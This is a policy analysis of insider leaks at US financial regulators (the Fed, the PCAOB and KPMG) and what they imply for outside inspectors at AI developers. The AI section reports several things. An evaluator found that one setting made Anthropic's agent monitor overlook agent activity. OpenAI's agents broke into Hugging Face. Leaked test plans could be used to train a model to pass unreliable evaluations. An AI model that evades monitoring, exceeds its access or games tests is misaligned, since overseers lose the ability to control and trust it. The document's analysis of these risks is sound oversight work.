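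The employee also has a better defence than the number of alerts suggests. During a long research career at the Fed, part of their job was to analyse formerly classified material. The Fed eventually publishes most FOMC documents, so an economist who studies past decisions will have many files that software flags as confidential even though they are available on the Fed's website. The Board itself had issued the unencrypted USB device. Someone who wanted to keep writing papers in retirement might have done much the same.

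The inspector general's office considered a misconduct investigation but decided that it had too little information. Derby quoted two reasons: many of the alerts had turned out to be false positives, and the available records did not clearly show what the employee had removed. The false positives count in the employee's favour, but the unclear records are not evidence either way, because the Board failed to check while the employee was still there. Nobody fully recovered the information.

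The controls had worked at least twice before that. Security staff found the copied files in 2021, and the email filter stopped the message in 2023. Each time, the Board accepted an explanation that was plausible by itself. One incident led only to a spoken warning and another to no warning, so whoever looked at the next incident could easily treat it as the first. The auditors blamed a "collective lack of action across multiple divisions", according to FedScoop.

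In one open recommendation, the inspector general asks the Board to review data loss logs whenever an employee or contractor leaves. In 2024, such a review would have given one person all 279 alerts before the employee's last day.

### Rogers and Thompson

John Rogers, a former senior adviser to the Board, shared restricted information with Chinese intelligence operatives in exchange for professorships at Chinese universities and substantial financial benefits, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit economic espionage and with making false statements to investigators. In February 2026 a jury convicted him of making false statements, and in July he received 38 months in prison for that offence.

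Two of the inspector general's 2026 reports describe an unnamed former employee whose story closely resembles this one. The employee began giving Board and FOMC information to Chinese operatives in 2017. The operatives posed as students at an academic institution and kept in touch by email. The employee also made several trips to China, which others paid for, to share information on Fed forecasts.

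Students, emails and invitations to lecture are a normal part of an economist's life, which makes this a good disguise. Travel alone would not have exposed it. Between March 2023 and March 2025, Board employees took their work devices on 3,948 international trips, of which about 1,100 (28%) were to high-risk or restricted countries. Nearly all of those were presumably innocent. A pattern, such as one person's repeated trips preceded by unusual printing, might have been easier to see. But the Board keeps its travel data in three separate systems, and nobody combines the data or routinely shares it with the people who review alerts.

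The verdict also provides little evidence of how well monitoring worked, because prosecutors could convict Rogers over what he told investigators without showing that an alert had flagged a document as it was leaving.

Robert Brian Thompson, a Richmond Fed examiner, traded on supervisory information and pleaded guilty to insider trading. Data loss software cannot detect an examiner who reads a file he is entitled to see, remembers it and then places an order through a private broker. Thompson's false statements to the Reserve Bank suggest that it relied on him to report his own trades. Brokerage records would be a better check because an examiner cannot edit them.

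Alerts also can't detect a conversation like Lacker's with Medley. File monitoring, which the Board has already paid for, would therefore miss some leaks even if it worked perfectly.

### Why so many alarms lead nowhere

Most employees flagged by monitoring software are doing their jobs, which makes the few leakers hard to find. Suppose 200 people leave an agency in a year and two of them are taking secrets. The software flags both, along with one in ten of the other 198, or about 20 people. A manager who assumes that all 22 are innocent will be right about 20 of them but will miss both leakers.

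Staff in that position learn from experience that alarms are false. The remedy is to make each check quick and specific by opening a few of the files before deciding what they are. The Board cannot easily tell whether its analysts do this. The inspector general's office sampled 30 of 130 travel-related alerts from early 2025 and found that the IT division had labelled six as false positives. The division's manual did not define the term or describe a typical case, so the office could not determine how the analysts had reached that conclusion.

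"False positive" can also cover several situations. The software may have misread a harmless file, flagged a file that was once secret but is now public, or flagged a secret file that an employee moved for a legitimate reason. The alert was correct only in the last case, where the employee needs a good explanation and someone should record it.

Closer monitoring also has drawbacks. A rule that treats every email to China as a warning sign would most hurt economists who have family or co-authors there, and some of them would leave. A whistleblower collecting evidence for Congress can look exactly like a leaker until somebody asks what the evidence is for. The Federal Reserve OIG found that the Board had no formal procedure for treating a suspected insider fairly and no detailed penalties for breaking its security rules. Managers who don't know what will happen to a colleague they report may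 prefer to dismiss suspicious activity as routine work, so better protection for the accused could lead to more referrals.

### The Board's promises and the Reserve Banks

The Board agreed with all nine recommendations in the July report, and with all nine in the September one. It also accepted those on travel and on access to bank files. Its main deadlines are close together:

- By the end of 2026, a central office to collect and analyse warnings from across the Board, a steering committee, common policies, clear thresholds for referrals, an anonymous way to report concerns and yearly training for everyone. All employees will also have to report international travel.
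- By the end of March 2027, a list of critical assets and the risks to them.
- By 30 June 2027, tighter access to files on large banks, with the first changes due by 30 September 2026.
- By the end of 2027, measures of how well the insider risk programme works.

The Board's programme is due up to three months before its list of critical assets, even though the inspector general's office wrote that the Board must define those assets before it can design the programme. The Board's written reply also gave no staff numbers or budget for the new office, although the recommendation had asked for dedicated money. The Board's agreement is weak evidence that change will follow, since the 2016 recommendation is still unmet after almost ten years. However, the Board has set dates this time, and three public reports in four months make delay more embarrassing.

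The inspector general's staff continue to find weaknesses. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Security Control Review of Select Information Systems* describes problems that may affect the Board's ability to notice unauthorised changes to two systems, one for currency and one for job candidates. The reviewers had other concerns about both systems and about a third, which stores confidential information about bank supervision.

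The promised office will be in Washington, while most examiners work for Reserve Banks. A separate review by the Board's staff of how those banks manage insider risk found many of the same faults. The system had no uniform list of critical assets, no standard rules on when to involve law enforcement and no central place to report an incident. The reviewers recommended a way to share information about terminated employees across the system.

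An earlier case had shown the need for that last measure. An employee left the Board after officials had identified serious insider risk concerns. Two Reserve Banks then considered the former employee for jobs, and the president of one of those banks met the candidate. A third Reserve Bank hosted a presentation of the candidate's research.

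## Do job moves between inspectors and inspected firms make leaks likelier?

A former inspector can bring a regulator's secrets to a new employer in three ways:

- by taking documents, on paper or on a drive
- by remembering what the documents contained
- by keeping a friend at the regulator who goes on supplying information.

A regulator can look for files that a former employee copied, but it can't check what that person remembers. Both the files and the memories go out of date, while a friend who still works at the regulator can keep sending new material for years.

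The Goldman leak depended mainly on Bansal's friend Gross, who sent him the documents after Bansal had left the Fed. Bansal also remembered a good deal about Bank A. Other insiders misused confidential information without changing jobs. Lacker was still president of the Richmond Fed when he spoke to Medley, and Thompson traded for his own profit while he was an examiner there.

### How KPMG learned which audits inspectors would check

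The accounting firm KPMG got secrets in all three ways from its regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 and the SEC oversees. Each year it selects some of a large firm's audits and examines the working papers. It tells the firm which audits it has selected only shortly before the inspection, so that nobody can tidy up the papers first.

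KPMG admitted the main facts in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), though the order's account of some private conversations rests on one participant's testimony. The firm badly needed better inspection results, because PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they checked in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% a year earlier. KPMG recruited Brian Sweet, a PCAOB associate director who had worked on the team inspecting the firm.

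In April 2015, shortly before he left, Sweet copied confidential files to his office computer. On his last day he moved them to a personal hard drive and also took paper documents. He now had the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the topics inspectors would focus on and the criteria they used to choose audits.

Sweet started at KPMG in May. He testified that David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality nationally, asked him at lunch on his first day whether the PCAOB would inspect a particular bank client. Sweet indicated that it would. The next day, by his account, Middendorf told him to be "completely loyal to KPMG and KPMG only". Within about two weeks, Thomas Whittle, the partner responsible for inspections, had the whole list. By then, the PCAOB had told KPMG about less than half of it.

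KPMG got the 2015 list too late to alter much, because it had already locked the papers for all but two of the audits. Sweet instead told partners why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so that they could prepare better answers. He also briefed a consultant whom KPMG had hired to predict the next year's selections. Sweet understood that he was to share everything he knew, from memory as well as from the files.

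In April 2016 he helped a colleague pitch for the audit of a Spanish bank by sending the colleague the PCAOB's criticisms of a different firm's audit of another Spanish bank. Goldman had used Fed papers in much the same way, to look better informed than its competitors.

### The friends who stayed behind

Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder was still an inspections leader at the PCAOB when he moved. While he pressed KPMG to hire her, she sent him a confidential document and told him that the PCAOB had cancelled one inspection. She kept working on KPMG inspections during her job search, against PCAOB rules, and took more confidential information when she left, according to the Justice Department's *Former PCAOB Inspections Leader And KPMG Executive Director Sentenced*. She joined KPMG in August 2015.

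Holder also had a friend at the PCAOB, Jeffrey Wada, who had once worked on KPMG inspections but now inspected another firm. In March 2016 Wada learned that he had not been promoted, and complained that the PCAOB had "screwed" him. On 28 March he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection.

KPMG received this list after it had issued its audit reports but within the 45 days that professional rules gave it to finish assembling the files. Middendorf, Whittle and David Britt, who co-led the firm's banking group, arranged a second review of the audit papers for seven of the banks. Britt disguised the review's purpose by telling partners that it was part of routine work on 35 banks. Sweet, Holder and others then suggested changes, and in some cases staff did audit work that they should have done before the firm signed its report.

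In 2016 the PCAOB's inspectors did not criticize how KPMG had checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where they had often found fault. They marked two of the audits they reviewed as examples of high quality. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the same area in six. The two groups of banks may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that the leak hid real weaknesses. No comparable figure exists for the harm done by the Goldman leak.

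In January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list for that year. The Justice Department's *Former PCAOB Employee Sentenced For Scheme To Steal Confidential PCAOB Information* recounts that he also sent her his résumé and asked for help getting a job at KPMG. In February he texted that he had "the grocery list" and passed on the final list of 47 companies. Middendorf called the information "too good not to use". The audits of these companies were still under way, so KPMG could have improved them far more than the earlier ones.

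Sweet warned one of the partners on the list, who became suspicious and reported the warning, and KPMG's management told the PCAOB. Holder then deleted messages, while Sweet burned evidence and gave KPMG's lawyers a false version of the list. At KPMG, as at Goldman, the leak was discovered because someone at the firm that stood to gain from it asked questions. Nothing in the SEC's order suggests that the PCAOB had noticed the copied files or Wada's calls.

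### The convictions that did not last

Prosecutors and the SEC charged six people in January 2018 (SEC, *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, 2018).

| Person | Part in the scheme | Result in the criminal court by 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweet | Took files, passed on the later lists | Guilty plea, no jail |
| Holder | Leaked to Sweet, then relayed Wada's lists | Guilty plea, 8 months in prison |
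| Wada | Leaked the 2016 and 2017 lists | Guilty verdict, 9 months, bail during appeal |
| Middendorf | Approved the use of the lists | Guilty verdict, a year and a day, bail during appeal |
| Whittle | Asked for the lists and directed their use | Guilty plea |
| Britt | Helped run and disguise the second review | Guilty plea, 6 months' home confinement |

Going Concern's *No Jail Time For Another One of the ‘KPMG 5’* reported the sentences of Sweet and Britt.

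KPMG agreed in June 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The penalty also covered widespread cheating on the firm's internal training exams, so only part of it can be attributed to the leak. Three years later the PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved. The Goldman settlements had imposed no similar penalty on Jiampietro's superiors.

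The wire fraud convictions depended on the inspection lists being property, a premise the *Blaszczak* ruling undermined. In July 2023 prosecutors conceded the point in a filing to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (*Motion Information Statement*), accepting that the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the court returned the case for dismissal that December. The government then dismissed the indictments of Middendorf and Wada with the trial court's approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). The convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty were also thrown out, including Holder's in March 2024, after she had served her sentence.

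The trial also casts some doubt on conspiracy to defraud the United States as an alternative charge for such leaks. The jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of it while convicting them of wire fraud. Holder had pleaded guilty to it, and Judge Paul Oetken vacated that conviction too, so that she wouldn't be worse off than her co-defendants. One verdict doesn't rule out the charge, but prosecutors can't assume a jury will convict on it, even when the facts are this strong.

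### Studies of who moves, and why

KPMG's scheme shows how a job move can lead to leaks, but not how often that happens. Most research on the revolving door is instead about whether regulators go easy on firms that might hire them.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used online CVs to track job moves from 1988 to 2013 among 34,064 people who had worked for a US bank regulator. Moves between regulators and the private sector, in both directions, came to about 9% of the group a year. In a comparison group that had never worked for a regulator, about 20% changed jobs each year.

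Lucca and his colleagues then tested two explanations for the moves. If regulators trade leniency for jobs, fewer of them should leave for the private sector when enforcement is strict. If they instead learn complicated rules and sell that expertise, more should leave when enforcement is strict, because banks need the expertise most then. The researchers counted severe public enforcement actions by state and year. When enforcement was tougher, departures rose slightly and arrivals at the regulators rose much more.

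The result is evidence against a general trade in favours. However, a statewide total can't show whether one examiner helped one bank, and the researchers called the evidence "admittedly naïve". It also doesn't cover leaks, because Sweet's CV would look the same whether or not he had taken a hard drive with him.

Shive and Forster (2017) studied the hiring firms in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, using data on executives at financial firms from 2001 to 2015. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, the sample included 994 listed firms, 31% of which had at least one former regulator on the board or in senior management.

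A firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced that it was hiring a former regulator. In the following quarter, the firm-specific volatility of its share price was about 7.5% lower than average. Firms also reduced their borrowing relative to their size. Shive and Forster found little evidence that fines or enforcement fell in the two years before or after the hire. They concluded that firms mostly wanted help managing risk, and that any exchange of favours was "not flagrant".

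The changes did not appear when the recruit came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. This could be because recruits from the firm's own regulator bring lawful expertise in that agency's rules, but it could also be because they bring confidential knowledge of what its examiners were about to look for, or still have friends there. A firm that knew its examiners' unpublished methods might well reduce the risks they cared about. Share prices and volatility are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

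### Signs of leaks in share trading

Three studies come closer to measuring leaks by looking for people who traded as though they knew something.

Reeb, Zhang and Zhao (2014), in *Insider Trading in Supervised Industries*, compared firms in supervised industries (finance, pharmaceuticals and utilities) with firms that have no industry regulator. They found more signs of insider trading at the supervised firms, especially in the first few days after a firm sent private information to its regulator. The signs were stronger in states with more political corruption or more lenient regulators. They estimated that this trading transferred over $1 billion a year from other investors.

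The researchers looked for three signs of insider trading: unusual price moves before news, a jump in short selling (bets that a price will fall) and order patterns that suggest informed trading. The price test covered 1,930 regulated firms and 4,638 others, according to *Study casts new light on insider trading* (Mathis, 2014). But the sample included only a little over a dozen commercial banks, alongside hundreds of insurers and utilities, so it provides only weak evidence about bank examiners.

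The suspicious trades could also come from a firm's own staff, who know its figures when they send them to a regulator. Reeb and his colleagues partly address this possibility, since they also found more suspicious trading when regulators held information that company insiders lacked. But Zhao told Mathis that "It's all indirect evidence" and that the traders' identities were unknown.

Two other studies connect trading to people's earlier jobs. Both examine the bank bailout of 2008–09, in which the Treasury bought shares in banks under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Insiders who knew how much their bank would get could buy its shares before the announcement.

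*Political Connections and the Informativeness of Insider Trades* (Jagolinzer, Larcker and colleagues, 2018) covers trades by directors and officers at 497 banks from 2005 to 2011. It identifies political connections from directors' current or past work at a bank regulator, the Fed, the Treasury or Congress. Before the crisis, connected insiders showed no skill in timing their trades. In the nine months when the government was paying out bailout money, the shares they bought did 8.89 percentage points better over the next month than the shares they sold. This pattern appeared only among connected insiders at banks that got bailout money.

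*Political connections and informed trading* (Akin, Coleman and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,062 board members at 225 bailed-out banks. Board members with government connections bought more shares before the bailout announcement at banks whose shares then did unusually well, while unconnected colleagues at the same bank did not. Only connections to the parts of government that dealt with finance mattered. Data from a freedom-of-information request also showed that connected insiders bought more when their bank was about to get a larger share of the money it had asked for.

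This is the best statistical evidence that former officials have access to secrets their colleagues lack, but it doesn't show how they got them. A bank might choose a director who used to work at the Treasury to handle its bailout application, and that director could then learn the outcome through the bank's own negotiations. Trading on it would be wrong, but it wouldn't require a leak from a friend in government. The studies also cover a brief emergency and decisions about public money, not bank examination papers.

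| Study | What it measures | Evidence of leaks? | Evidence on job moves? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lucca and colleagues | Careers and enforcement | No | Yes |
| Shive and Forster | Hiring, share prices, risk and fines | No | Yes |
| Reeb and colleagues | Suspicious trading at supervised firms | Indirect | No |
| Jagolinzer and colleagues | Well-timed trades by bank insiders | Indirect | Past or current government work |
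| Akin and colleagues | Well-timed purchases by board members | Indirect | Past government work |

None of them compares how often people leak after a job move with how often they leak while staying put, and the size of any added risk is unknown. The cases do give good reason to think that moves raise the risk. Bansal, Sweet and Holder all had a new employer that could profit from their old employer's confidential information, and Wada wanted to work for one. But people make hundreds of such moves every year, and only a handful have led to a known leak.

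### The case for letting regulators leave

Defenders of the revolving door say that it helps firms comply with the rules and encourages regulators to enforce them firmly (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, 2025). An examiner who hopes to join a bank one day has a reason to enforce the rules firmly, because doing so helps build a reputation for expertise.

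Some evidence links job moves to tougher regulation. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who move between the public and private sectors issue more enforcement actions and oversee more complex rules than those who don't. Lucca and colleagues cite earlier work by Agarwal and others, who found that state regulators left for the private sector more often where they had given banks harsher ratings.

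Restrictions on later jobs may also make it harder to recruit. About 88% of the people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The median stay was six years, but people with a master's degree, law degree or doctorate stayed about two years less than others. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on later jobs could make this problem worse.

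These are good arguments against treating every departure as corrupt, but they do little to address the worry about leaks, because a strict inspector can still take documents. Sweet had written critical comments about KPMG's audits while at the PCAOB, and he was valuable to the firm partly because he knew what inspectors would criticise. Banks that value expertise in tough enforcement may also value the unpublished documents behind it.

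### What the cooling-off rules cover

For one year after leaving their agency, senior examiners in the US may not knowingly accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank they examined or from certain related companies. The ban comes from a 2004 act on intelligence reform and appears in 12 USC 1820(k). The Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) sets out how the bank regulators put it into effect.

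The rule covers people who served as the bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. Those who break it can be banned from the industry for up to five years, fined up to $250,000, or both. The Fed's chair can waive the rule in special circumstances.

In November 2016, two years after the Goldman leak became public, the Federal Reserve (2016) expanded the group of examiners covered from about 100 to about 250. The group had mostly consisted of the lead examiner at each large bank, and now also included deputies, enterprise risk officers and team leaders. A second new rule barred former Reserve Bank officers, the more senior staff, from representing a bank or anyone else before Fed employees for a year after leaving. During that year, current Reserve Bank employees could not discuss official business with them.

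The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners* (2020) reports that Reserve Banks struggled to decide who counted as a team leader. The inspector general's staff visited four Reserve Banks, including New York, and found that in 2017 and 2018 no senior examiner had taken a job that triggered the ban. The rule may have deterred people, or few senior examiners may want to make the kind of move it covers.

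In its *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners and Work Paper Reviews* (2021), the Federal Reserve Board clarified who counts as a senior examiner. The examiner must hold a leading role at a single institution and be expected to spend over 70% of their time on it for at least two months in a row. Examiners of community banks are exempt. In the programme for the largest and most complex institutions, the ban covers only the head of each permanent team and the deputy, so the other team leaders there are once again not covered.

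The same letter requires a review of the working papers of any examiner, senior or not, who joins a bank they examined in the previous year. Independent staff check whether the examiner softened findings to win the job. The letter does not require them to check whether the examiner copied files.

When Bansal left in 2014, the New York Fed already told leavers to take nothing confidential and limited their business contact with it.

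### Which leaks would the rules have stopped?

The table assumes that people obey the employment ban, which an outsider can check fairly easily, but might secretly break the other rules.

| Rule | Taking documents | Using memory | A friend inside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-year statutory ban | Delays use at the examined bank | Delays use at the examined bank | Delays the job, but the friend can wait |
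| 2016 extension to more examiners | Same delay for more people | Same delay for more people | Same delay for more people |
| 2016 contact rule for former officers | No effect | No effect | Forbids official talk, but relies on both friends |
| Review of working papers | Looks for soft findings, not missing files | No effect | No effect |
| New York Fed's exit instructions | Forbid it, but rely on the leaver | Cannot remove what someone knows | No effect |
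| New York Fed's limit on business contact | No effect | No effect | Forbids some contact, but relies on both friends |

None of these rules would have kept Bansal from joining Goldman. He was already under the statutory ban, which is why he got an ethics notice, but the ban did not cover jobs at advisers such as Goldman. The 2016 extension would have added nothing. The contact rule would have applied only if he had ranked as an officer, and Gross was already breaking a stricter rule each time he sent a document. The contact rule would mainly have helped investigators, who could have acted on proof of a conversation about official business without proving that a particular secret had been shared.

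A one-year ban at the PCAOB modelled on the banking rule would have done more, if it had covered Sweet and Holder. Sweet could not have started at KPMG until April 2016, when the 2015 inspection list was no longer useful, though the selection criteria and his memory of how inspectors worked would still have been of some use. Holder could not have joined until August 2016, so Wada would have had no friend at KPMG to phone in March 2016. But her ban would have ended by February 2017, when Wada supplied the most useful list.

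A waiting period therefore works best against information that soon goes out of date. A bank's rating is useful until the next examination and an inspection list for a few months, so a year is about right for both. A draft examination framework can stay useful for longer, and a friend who still works at the Fed can keep supplying current information.

Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the financial crisis, has gone further and called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they have regulated, PBS reported. A ban covering only the banks a person had examined would have the same gap as the one-year rule, because Bansal could still have worked for an adviser to Bank A. If the ban covered every bank the agency oversees, few skilled people would take a job there.

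A better reform would restrict what former examiners can work on as well as where they can work. A former examiner could join an adviser or a rival but, for a year, could not do any work concerning a bank they had supervised, including internal work that the client never sees. This would have closed the loophole that Goldman's lawyers relied on. It would restrict examiners much less than banning them from whole firms, although the new employer would have to enforce it.

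Only the regulator can do much about leaks from an employee who stays when a friend leaves for an inspected firm. It could ask staff to report contacts with former colleagues who now work for inspected firms or their advisers, and limit access to files those colleagues might want. Wada no longer inspected KPMG, so he had no obvious need for the list of KPMG audits selected for inspection. The PCAOB could also have changed its selections whenever someone who knew them left for an audit firm. That would have made Sweet's copy of the list useless without restricting his career.

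## What do these cases imply for inspectors at AI developers?

Very few outsiders have had the access to an AI developer that bank examiners have to a bank. In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened its internal monitoring systems to an outside evaluator, and one person came for three weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let in more outsiders. AI inspectors, who may be government employees or outside auditors, get nonpublic access to a developer's models, systems or records. Some will later want to work for a company they inspected, as Sweet did at KPMG, or for one of its rivals.

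### Who has access now

Most outside testing of AI models is remote. The developer gives the tester online access to a model, often before its release, and the tester measures what the model can do. A remote tester sees the model's answers, but not the company's code, internal messages or staff.

The US government's testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI has no permanent head and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an executive order signed in June asks developers for a month's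 access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with developers. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the source code.

Some of the deepest access so far has gone to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's visits to Anthropic and OpenAI as embedded assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. At Anthropic, a METR employee looked for ways to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In July and August, staff from METR and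 another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

More inspectors may soon work at AI developers. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed, under an accord with the White House, to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report). Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor could monitor model safety by reading company reports in its own office, so the accord may create fewer inspectors than it appears to.

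| Who | Access | Duty of confidentiality | Limits on later jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISSI | Tests models by agreement | Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law | Limits on representing others before the government, but no general ban on joining a developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement | Civil Service Code, which still applies after staff leave | The government can delay some jobs or attach conditions |
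| EU AI Office | Can request access by law | Professional secrecy, which outlasts the job | Staff must report new work for two years, and the Commission can forbid some of it |
| METR and Redwood Research | Short visits by agreement | Contract with the developer | Whatever the contract provides |
| Auditors under the accord | Not yet defined | No common rule among the published pledges | No common rule among the published pledges |

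In the United States, the people with the deepest access therefore work under private contracts, while testers who see less are subject to a criminal secrecy law. A contract can be strict, but a nonprofit that depends on a developer's invitation has little power to negotiate it, and the public may never see the terms.

Federal law also bars CAISI's staff from working on matters that affect a company's finances while they negotiate a job there. It would not generally stop an evaluator from joining the company soon after finishing the work. The one-year ban on senior examiners applies to jobs at banks, and a similar accounting rule applies to audits of company accounts.

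People already move in both directions between AI developers and the bodies that test their models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, and Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. These moves are not evidence of misconduct, and testing bodies would struggle to find skilled staff without them.

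In October, the Chinese news service 财联社 reported in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were recruiting officials from the Trump administration. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Neither group consists of inspectors, so we can learn little from these moves about the risk of leaks.

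There is no well-documented case of an AI inspector leaking a developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues base their warnings about leaks on rules from industries other than AI, including banking and nuclear power. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because embedded work began in 2026 and a leak by word of mouth may never be discovered.

### Plans for permanent inspectors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI later promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

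Leicht, in *Send Them In*, wants the US government to secure third-party evaluators access to AI developers. Others want the government itself to inspect the developers. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* models its proposal on bank supervision and notes that in 2014 the Fed had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The essay builds on *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025), which argues for supervisors with broad powers to demand information.

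*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes the most ambitious plan, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies to check that both countries were keeping to an agreed slowdown. They could read internal messages, work logs and code, and question employees. An inspector's own government would be one of the most likely buyers of the companies' secrets.

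Congress has only draft legislation so far. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June, has sections on the US testing centre and on independent verification. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

### What could leak, and who would pay for it

| Secret | Can someone remember it? | Likely buyers | When it loses value |
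| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | No | Foreign states, criminals, some rivals | When better models are widely available |
| Training methods | Often | Rivals, foreign states | When others discover them or move on |
| Unreleased capabilities and release dates | Yes | Rivals, investors | At release |
| Security flaws | Often | Foreign states, criminals | When the developer fixes them |
| Pending findings and test plans | Yes | The inspected company, rivals, investors | At publication, or after the test |

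Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a full copy and enough computers can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. The files are far too large to memorise, so to leak them an inspector would have to copy them or help someone else break in. This makes weights the easiest of these secrets to protect with technical controls, even though their theft could do the most damage. An established American company would find it hard to use a rival's stolen weights without risking discovery.

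A training method could more easily leak through the revolving door, because an engineer who knows that a particular approach worked, or that an expensive one failed, can save a new employer months of experiments without bringing any files. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that supervisors are unlikely to need training algorithms. That may be true of inspectors who check safety tests, but not of those in AI Frontiers' plan, who would have to understand research well enough to recognise a forbidden experiment.

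Release dates matter because a model has only a short time in the lead. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that developers recover a large part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. A rival who knew the date could launch its own model sooner or cut its prices. Government decisions can also affect these dates. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the Trump administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. A federal tester who learns that the government will hold a model back is in much the same position as a Federal Reserve employee who knows an interest-rate decision before it is announced.

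Even a security flaw that is hard to find can be very easy to pass on, because a person who has found it can describe it in one sentence. METR's employee found that changing one setting could make Anthropic's software misclassify the activity of its own agents, so that the monitoring system was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw highly non-obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

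The inspected company itself has reason to want pending findings. A developer that learns the result early can prepare its lawyers and public statement, as Goldman hoped to help Bank A prepare after hearing the bank's rating. Leaked test plans are more dangerous, because a developer could train a model on the test questions until it passed, much as KPMG improved its audit files. The inspection would then be unreliable and might leave a dangerous model looking safe.

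Investors became more likely buyers of leaked findings when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Google, Meta and Nvidia were already public, but they have other large businesses, while Anthropic depends mainly on its models. A finding that delayed an important release could noticeably move its share price. To trade on the finding, an investor would only need to know that bad news was coming, without any technical details.

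### Which of the Fed's failures could happen again?

The kind of leak most likely to recur is one from an inspector to a former colleague who has gone to work for a developer. Gross sent Bansal documents after Bansal had moved to Goldman, and an evaluator who joins a developer will likewise have former colleagues who know about the next test. Few people are qualified to test advanced models, and many of them have worked with the people who build the models.

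Bansal's ethics notice did not stop him working for Bank A's adviser, and a similar gap would be even more serious in AI. A ban on working only for the inspected developer would leave out its direct competitors, the employers with the most to gain. Charnock and colleagues recognise this and suggest a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor, which goes further than the banking rule they cite as a precedent.

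Gross got documents out by emailing them to a private address. This should be easier to prevent on a developer's premises, where the company can issue its own devices and block outside email. But inspectors also write drafts, discuss findings and keep notes at their own organisations, where the developer cannot protect the material.

Goldman's bankers were so used to seeing confidential papers from clients that one more document did not seem suspicious. Staff at an audit firm that works for several AI developers could become used to confidential material in the same way. The danger would grow if the firm also sold advice, because staff trying to win a contract with one developer would know what the firm's auditors had seen at another.

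Lacker's silent confirmation to Medley involved no document, and the same thing could easily happen in AI. Only a handful of important models are being tested at any time, so an investor has a good chance of guessing which one an evaluator has seen, and could mention a rumour about its safety tests to see how the evaluator reacts. Evaluators would have to refuse every such conversation.

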